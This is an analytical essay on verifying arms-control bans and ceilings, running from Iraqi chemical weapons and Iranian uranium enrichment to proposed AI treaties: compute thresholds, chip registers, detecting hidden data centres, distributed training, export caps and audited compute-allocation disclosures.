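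Further searches that found nothing could lower the probability of a hidden stock, but not to zero. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a stock exists, and that a season of inspections would have a 60 per cent chance of finding it if it does. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that it exists falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. A second season with no finds lowers it to about 14 per cent. An analyst who thinks the inspectors are easily fooled will lower it much more slowly.

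Inspectors got clearer answers when they had something to measure. They found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile had flown further than 150 kilometres in tests, and Iraq began to destroy its stock under their supervision. The inspectors had less than four months in the country before the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stock in 1991, though shells and rockets from before then kept turning up. So Iraq had held almost no chemical weapons for over a decade but could not prove it. Its government was partly to blame, since it obstructed inspectors for years and had some interest in keeping Iran unsure about its weapons. Verifying a ceiling would have depended on the same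 bad records, but a ceiling might have left room for a few forgotten shells, each of which violated the ban.

### Uranium: a small programme or none

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas at high speed. The same machines can make fuel or bomb material, so seeing one run does not reveal its owner's purpose.

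In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

| What the agreement limited | Ceiling | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium gas, containing about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |

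Under the three ceilings together, Iran would have needed just under a year to make the material for a bomb, close to the one-year warning that American negotiators wanted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing that much at 90 per cent enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Starting from the full permitted stock would have saved about 900 units, leaving about 4,500. Iran's 5,060 old centrifuges could each do about 0.9 units a year, or about 4,600 in total.

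The level of enrichment matters most because the early steps take the most work. Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes nearly three-quarters of the work of getting to 90 per cent, and reaching 60 per cent takes about 98 per cent of it. Starting from 60 per cent, making enough material for one bomb takes only about 100 more units of enrichment work, which 300 old centrifuges could do in four or five months. So how large a violation must be to matter depends on the stock. A secret hall of 300 machines, which would have been a minor threat with the 2015 stock, would be a serious one with a stock at 60 per cent.

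These ceilings were verifiable while inspectors had access. The IAEA had instruments and cameras at Natanz and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge rotors. It found that Iran kept to the enrichment limits until July 2019, more than a year after President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement. Inspectors then confirmed that the stock had passed 300 kilograms. Iran had announced beforehand that it would exceed the limit, so this did not test whether inspectors could detect a secret violation.

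The Trump administration demanded zero enrichment when it resumed talks with Iran in 2025. On verification alone, there is a good case for zero. Inspectors would no longer have to measure flows of uranium through a working plant, and a secret plant could not draw on lawful rotor factories or staff. A ban would also remove some excuses. In 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran was openly making 60 per cent material. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations. Under a ban on enrichment, Iran could not have given that explanation without admitting a violation.

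Supporters of a cap reply that a secret plant is the main danger, and that a ban on enrichment at Natanz would not help anyone find one. Foreign governments and an Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002 and Fordow in 2009 from outside the inspection system. A zero-enrichment agreement could include the same inspections of mines, mills and workshops as a cap. The stronger argument for a cap is political, since Iran accepted unusually intrusive inspections in exchange for keeping some enrichment and might not accept them if it had to give up enrichment entirely.

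A ban would also need to define what it prohibits. Centrifuges that enrich uranium can also separate isotopes of other elements for medical use, and the 2015 agreement planned such work at Fordow. A ban on enriching uranium would still allow centrifuges for that work. A ban on all centrifuges would be easier to check, but it would stop the medical work too.

By late 2026 inspectors could not verify either rule. Just before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency the next month. The IAEA reported in November 2026 that it had no information about the highly enriched stock and no access to the bombed sites, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under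 current circumstances* (2026). Inspectors had also never visited an enrichment plant in Isfahan province that Iran declared in 2025.

Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported that the two governments had by then been at war for eight months and that mediated talks had produced no breakthrough. Iran's foreign ministry said on 15 November that it did not plan to suspend or reduce enrichment, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Iran also refused to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. It told the IAEA that monitoring talks could not proceed under threat of attack but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear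 agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

Any new agreement would have to begin with the missing stock. If inspectors can account for only 400 of the 440 kilograms, the other 40 might be under rubble, lost in processing or hidden in a tunnel, and 40 kilograms is nearly enough for a bomb. Choosing a ban over a cap would not resolve that doubt, just as banning Iraq's weapons did not settle what had happened to the 6,500 bombs.

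### On sight, or only by purpose?

A ban is easier to verify when an inspector who finds the banned item can tell that it is illegal without the owner's help. A bomb built to spread sarin is recognizably illegal, so a ban on it keeps the main advantage that bans have over ceilings. Uranium enriched beyond an agreed level can be identified by measurement, so a ban on it keeps that advantage as long as inspectors can get close enough to measure. With chlorine, a fermenter or an AI chip, legality depends on what the owner means to do, so inspectors need records of quantities and uses, which is the kind of accounting that a ceiling requires.

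The lawful version can also be a weapon. The SS-25 missile was permitted, but it resembled the banned SS-20 closely enough that inspectors went to Votkinsk.

Drafters can sometimes ban something that is easier to verify. The INF Treaty banned missiles but not their warheads, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans gas bombs but allows chlorine for lawful uses. Banning a recognisable part works well if the prohibited activity requires it. But Syria's air force could drop chlorine in improvised barrels, so a ban on purpose-built bombs would not have been enough.

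## How would a ban on AI training above a threshold be verified?

Seismographs can detect a large nuclear test from abroad, but a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP produces no such signal. The heavy data traffic between the chips stays inside the data centre, and from outside, a data centre used to train an illegal model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Proposals to ban large training runs therefore focus on finding and monitoring the chips.

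The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts of a treaty to do this, with the full text and a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

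### What the MIRI draft would ban

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Lawful without permission |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Lawful with approval and supervision |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The main threshold is low enough that the draft would have banned training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that anyone could download by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it.

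The separate limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty could not recall the published copies, but it could try to stop anyone from improving them much.

Before a run in the supervised band, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP required. Inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could also permit runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, unless either country vetoed the exception. An inspector who discovered a very large run would therefore still need to check whether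 it had a permit, just as an inspector who found a flask of sarin in a government laboratory would need to check whether it was allowed.

The draft's most useful rule for verification is that any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be at a declared site. Each country would register the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where it had them, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body had certified its destruction.

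This lets inspectors identify a violation without knowing what the chips were computing or how many others the country owns. Finding 200 H100s in an undeclared warehouse is enough. START similarly confined mobile missile launchers to declared areas. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove intent. At a declared site, finding chips does not show a violation, because the chips and most of their uses are lawful there.

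### Three tasks for inspectors

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rule, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find hidden existing chips. Most of the proposals focus on the first task and offer less for the other two.

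Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could control the chips at declared sites, mainly because inspectors could cut the power if cameras, instruments and records left them in doubt. This is a judgement about what should be possible, and it assumes that the measures listed in the MIRI draft are sufficient. Scher and colleagues themselves describe research on AI verification as nascent.

Tracking new chips looks manageable because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, much as they watched the factory gate at Votkinsk, and the treaty would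 halt production at any plant where they could not do this. Some of the same plants also make phone processors, but AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large memory. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

The United States restricts exports of its best chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025. Those smugglers did not have to evade a worldwide chip register or factory inspectors, so their success is weak evidence about whether tracking would work. But because of such smuggling, a treaty would probably begin with many chips in undeclared locations.

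Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding those hidden chips the hardest task and the one most likely to fail first. The other tasks concern chips that inspectors already know about. If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, the search would need to succeed only once, at the start, because nobody could add to the hidden stock afterwards. But that search faces the problem of the incomplete first list, which inspectors of Syria's chemical weapons could not solve in 12 years.

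### How many chips could stay hidden?

Investigators can identify the owners of most frontier AI chips from sales records and company accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset built from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in a general category for China and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

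Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities housing only about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. It searched public sources for large sites only, so a government with legal powers and spies should do much better. But even small errors matter, because one per cent of the stock is about 200,000 chips. If those were as fast as H100s and somebody brought them together, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in under four hours.

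Satellites can help with the largest sites, mostly because chips produce so much heat.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

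Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if nobody is trying to hide them, sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. A facility with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers on such a small building stands out.

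The figure is based largely on one test, in which a computer program looked for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single open study cannot establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Four misses are also too few to show how quickly detection rates fall as sites get smaller.

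Electricity records are a second, independent clue, because AI chips draw a heavy load day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States government has identified 137 such mines. An inspector would have to go inside to tell these sites from an AI data center, though Scher and colleagues expect the racks and cooling equipment to make the difference obvious.

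All this assumes that the owner has not tried to hide the site. A government that did try could weaken several of these signs at once. Koopmanschap and Barten write that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could not then be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They call the range very uncertain and say that concealment needs more study.

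### Where the threshold sits

Other proposals set a much higher threshold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) would ban runs only above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. The other four proposals don't specify a number.

An inspector can convert these thresholds into numbers of chips and days of training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, but real runs achieve less because they lose time moving data around. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, ten thousand chips do 4 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

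| Threshold (FLOP) | Time with 10,000 H100s | Time with 1,000 | Time with 100 | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | About 80 |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | About 800 |
| 10^26 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | About 8,000 |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years | About 80,000 |

Satellites can reliably detect sites with roughly 10,000 H100s or more, which can be compared with the last column. A cheat willing to wait a year can break a limit of 10^24 with a cluster that fits in a shipping container, and a limit of 10^25 with one that has the cooling equipment of a hospital. Satellites would be of little use in enforcing either limit, and their usefulness is borderline at 10^26. Breaking a limit of 10^27 within a year would require a site about eight times larger than the smallest that satellites can reliably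 find.

These times are on the slow side. Scher and colleagues assume that developers would use less precise 8-bit numbers and keep the chips busy half the time, which gives about 10^15 useful operations a second per chip. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, and every time in the last column would fall by a factor of 2.5. The same assumption explains their limit on clusters, since sixteen H100s would reach the supervised band in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban threshold.

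Two of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. *A Narrow Path* would ban any cluster faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, the full speed of about 10,000 H100s. At realistic speeds, such a cluster would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a developer would hit the speed limit long before the training limit. A cluster that broke the speed limit would also be about large enough for satellites to see. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a cluster at that limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in nine and a half months.

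A higher threshold is easier to enforce, but it may permit the models that the ban is meant to prevent. The risk from a breach also depends on how far above the threshold training becomes dangerous. A secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the MIRI treaty, but it would use less computation than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, which is already public. Suppose that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would then cross the treaty's threshold within a month but would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, giving inspectors that long to find it.

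The extra time could make up for a low chance of discovery. If a hidden site has a 5 per cent chance of exposure each month, the chance rises to 39 per cent over a run of nine and a half months and to more than 99 per cent over eight years. The monthly chance would probably be lower for a small site, which has fewer staff and suppliers who might talk.

The INF Treaty left a similar gap between what it banned and what was dangerous. But MIRI allows no margin for a dangerous violation. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once". If they are right, the smallest significant violation is one successful secret project, and 10^24 is a safe threshold only while such a project would need far more computation than that.

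### A threshold that has to keep falling

Estimates differ on how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared models across many tests, estimated a factor of about six. The computation needed for a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years at the lower rate, or about two and a half years at the higher one.

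Hidden clusters could shrink at the same pace. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today, 10,000 would be enough in about two years at a threefold annual improvement, or in about 15 months at a sixfold one. A site with 10,000 would be close to the smallest that satellites can find. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

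Leading models may already need less computation than many people assumed. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP. A user of the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

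A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The worry about hidden sites is reasonable, because 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, and satellites might miss a site of that size. A developer cheating at such a site would also need algorithms as good as Anthropic's, which are not public.

The MIRI draft would let the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Each reduction would make more small sites relevant to verification, and inspectors would have to search again to find them.

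The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this but think it necessary, because without it enforcement would eventually require monitoring ordinary home computers. They propose to verify the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

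That is few enough people to keep in touch with, but an idea is much harder to find than a data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with common hardware might be able to pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. Inspectors can use at least some physical evidence to verify a training ban, but its long-term value would depend on a research ban, for which there is very little physical evidence to check.

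A threshold set too low cannot be enforced. When MIRI published its reasons for the 10^24 figure, a commenter argued that the choice should depend on what governments can enforce. If superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, which the commenter thought possible, a single H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day, and no inspectors could prevent it.

Another response would be to measure something other than computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss would reflect improvements in algorithms, which a FLOP count would miss. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code. Measuring loss also would not help inspectors find hidden sites, because they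 can measure a model's loss only after finding the model.

### Training spread across many sites

Everything so far assumes that a large run needs a large building. Training has usually needed one because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and cites research that cut the required bandwidth to about a hundredth. Leading models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and it is unclear whether the dispersed methods can keep up. If they do, the paper warns, within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect the largest runs.

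Dispersing the chips would make the 16-chip rule much less useful. Suppose a cheat divides 10,000 H100s among 625 sites of 16, and each site has a 1 per cent chance of attracting attention in a year. The chance that all of them escape notice is 0.99^625, or about 0.2 per cent, so somebody will almost certainly notice at least one. Anybody may own 16 chips, though, and the owner can deny any connection with the other sites. The network is still illegal, because the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, but to prove it inspectors would have to link one site to the rest.

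MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original draft dealt with this poorly. It adds a second limit, under which any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must also be registered. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model on dispersed chips and require five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried.

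The network would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates chip tracking, whistleblowers, limits on unregistered hardware and ordinary intelligence work as the best defences. It considers monitoring internet traffic unreliable because a determined developer could evade it.

### Would anyone find the last few chips?

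Supporters of a ban rely less on satellites than on the fact that a few companies own most of the chips. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Registering these five companies' data centres would quickly cover most of the world's supply. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips remain outside the system, even if they are a small share of the total.

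Under their timetable, governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. Finding the clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years, although the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to bring in everything. Even a cluster of 100 could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months, so governments could not fully enforce the ban for the first year or two.

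Verification would also have a gap if some countries refused to join. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling the supply of advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter or detect dangerous projects elsewhere. This argument is more convincing for countries that would have to buy chips from the coalition than for a country that already had a large stock.

Finding smaller sites depends heavily on people who know about them. The draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum, and some people working on a secret project might report it because they fear superintelligence themselves. MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee the silence of everyone who maintained a network of tens of thousands of sites. That seems right, but a cluster of 80 chips in one room might need only a few trusted staff. Large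 organisations can keep secrets too, as the Soviet germ-weapons programme did for years.

A tip or a satellite image is most useful if inspectors can then visit the site. The draft allows challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 visits a year in any one country. Twenty is not many, given how many sites might need checking. At least 1,300 data centres worldwide draw a megawatt or more, according to the estimates Koopmanschap and Barten use, and there are also hospitals and cold stores that look like them.

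The approval rule is a more serious weakness. Scher and colleagues modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand one. But their draft requires the consent of every member of an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore lawfully block an inspection of its own territory, even if the other's satellites had photographed a suspicious cooling plant there. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how these two countries, which are the best able to hide a large cluster, would check each other.

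## How would compute quotas and other AI ceilings be verified?

Governments could allow large training runs but cap the number of chips in each country, the share of computing power a developer spends on research, or the capabilities of finished models. Inspectors would have to count hardware to check a chip cap, read company records to check a research share, and test models to check a capability limit.

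### Chip caps in American export law

No treaty caps AI chips. The closest example is a US export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued in January 2025. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the rule as the groundwork for controls on the most advanced models and the computing power used to create them.

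The Framework sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Most countries were in the second tier, each with a total allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027.

Large cloud companies from top-tier countries could apply for a status exempting them from these allocations. In return, a company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. It also had to report regularly to the department and let American officials review its sites.

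Suppose such a company has a million H100-equivalents, with 70,000 of them, exactly 7 per cent, in Brazil. If it retires 100,000 old chips in Texas, the Brazilian share rises to 7.8 per cent, and the company is over the limit although nothing in Brazil has changed. An official who counted every chip in Brazil would still need the company's worldwide total to know whether it was complying.

The country allocations also excluded small orders. A customer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the allocation, so thirty customers could together import about 51,000 in one year, slightly more than the country's allocation for all three years. A developer could also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes that the rule added a compliance "red flag" for cloud providers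 where advanced AI training was involved.

The department never got to test how well it could keep count. BIS, its export-control bureau, gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework and not enforce it.

The department has since set volume limits case by case. In November 2025 it authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In January 2026 it made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, provided the volume stayed below half of what American customers bought.

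The United States imposed all of these export rules unilaterally, and they did not limit how many chips it could have itself. The department could check them largely at the point of sale, because a few American companies design most of the chips and know how many they have sold. A treaty with China would have to cover chips that China makes for itself, and China would want to count American chips too.

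### What smugglers teach about counting

Sales records show where a chip was supposed to go, but smuggled chips end up elsewhere. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, nine times the allocation that an ordinary second-tier country would have had for three years. Nobody has an official count of smuggled chips.

Criminal cases show how a count can go wrong. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they showed auditors dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China. If the allegation is true, the auditors could have counted every box correctly and still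 got the number of working servers wrong.

A chip register would make such tricks harder. Each chip would have an entry with its serial number, owner and location, and inspectors would visit a random sample. Recent Nvidia chips also contain a cryptographic key that can prove a working chip's identity, which a sticker or a dummy chip cannot do. Nvidia added the keys to help customers protect their data. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the response came from the chip in the rack.

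Inspectors can find gaps in a chip register by checking a small random sample. If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the register lists 50,000 chips or 5 million. To detect a shortfall of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, inspectors would need to check about 3,000. A missing chip might have burned out, so one gap would not prove diversion, but the owner would have to explain it.

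The sample covers only chips on the register. As with labels on missiles, the method depends on a complete initial list, and many smuggled chips would not be on it.

### How much does a 1 per cent error matter?

Suppose a treaty allows a country 5 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can count them to within 1 per cent. The country could then have 50,000 more chips than the inspectors think. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second each, those extra chips would together do 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

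The country's lawful chips could do the same run in 14 hours. If the treaty limits only the number of chips, such a run is legal and the hidden 50,000 add 1 per cent to the country's computing power. The hidden chips become dangerous if the treaty also restricts how the country uses its declared chips, because the country could then do forbidden work only on the hidden ones. A count accurate enough to preserve a rough balance between two countries may therefore be too inaccurate to support a limit on training.

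The same percentage error matters far less in a small country. One per cent of a 50,000-chip allocation is 500 chips, which would take about 16 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Inspectors could also agree on the number of chips but disagree about their total computing power. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s by peak speed. If a country with 2 million TPUv7s argues that each is worth only 2.2 H100s in practice, its declared total falls by 200,000 H100-equivalents, four times the counting error above. A treaty would have to fix the conversion rates in advance, much as SALT fixed the number of warheads for each type of missile.

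### Measuring what a company does with its chips

The AI Futures Project, an American group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, wants to limit how companies use their chips. Its *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report what they use their compute for and that outside auditors check the reports. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out the procedure in detail.

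The company first logs every job its chips run, including the chip type, time window and GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). For research jobs, the log also includes the code, the datasets and the person responsible. For customer jobs, it includes the model, the account, the amount of text processed and whether the output was later used in training. The company also keeps transcripts, except where it has promised the customer not to retain data.

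Next, the company converts the GPU-hours to a common unit and uses AI systems and human reviewers to classify each job. The most important category is "capabilities" work, which is anything that helps make AI more capable, including training runs, experiments with better algorithms, and producing or filtering training data. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, for example in spare machines and newly installed racks.

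The developer then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities research. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first in the safety framework that California already requires of large developers, and later in financial disclosures or another channel that carries real liability. Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure.

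Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with a made-up company before and after it shifts its compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap Dean and Larsen propose is tighter than the one in this example, at 15 per cent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. They think a year would probably not be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

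Lifland argues that if governments only delay training runs, companies will keep improving their algorithms and progress will jump when the runs resume. A cap on compute for all capabilities work would also slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But because the cap is a share of a company's total compute, a company that cut capabilities work from 66 to 15 per cent would be using as much compute for that work as before once its total had doubled a little more than twice.

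### What could an auditor miss?

According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see is being used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. If either is false, the percentage changes. Missing chips are a problem even if they are used lawfully, because they count toward the company's total compute.

Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure would be too weak if companies were trying hard to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then. This figure is a design estimate, since nobody has yet run such an audit against a company determined to cheat.

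If the 6 per cent is a share of total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the cap allows. That would still be less than a third of the 66 per cent in the example, so most of the slowdown would remain. A limit on individual training runs would be weakened more. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent is 60,000 of them, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks.

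The company could also misclassify capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that it is hard to give "a crisp definition" of such work and that there are many edge cases. For example, training a model to find its own coding mistakes may make it safer, but could also make it a better programmer. They would count any job that helps capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and accept some vagueness as long as no large gains can go uncounted.

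If this broad definition counts safety research that happens to improve a model towards the 15 per cent, companies have a reason to do less of it. Exempting such research would instead encourage them to describe more of their work as safety research. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguous accounting creates loopholes and argue that the rules should not discourage companies from reducing risks.

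The random sample of 30 projects would help detect large abuses. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities research were really capabilities work, the sample would include at least one such project about 96 per cent of the time. If the proportion were 2 per cent, the chance would be 45 per cent. The reviewers would still have to recognise the project from its description. Research disguised as customer traffic would be in a different category, so it would not appear in the sample.

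Dean and Larsen also worry that a company could rent outside chips or use another company's model for its research, neither of which would appear in its own logs. They want companies to state explicitly that they are not doing this. A false statement would carry legal risk, and a board that feared liability might investigate its own staff, though employees could still deceive the leadership.

Liability is a weaker threat between governments, since one country's courts cannot easily punish another's officials for a false declaration. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless recommends moving from domestic limits to international ones as early as possible. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that international inspectors identify the jobs using the most compute and audit whether they are capabilities research. This would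 save inspectors a lot of work, but it would give cheaters a reason to split research into smaller jobs.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this deal, which it calls Plan A, but says it does not expect events to go this way.

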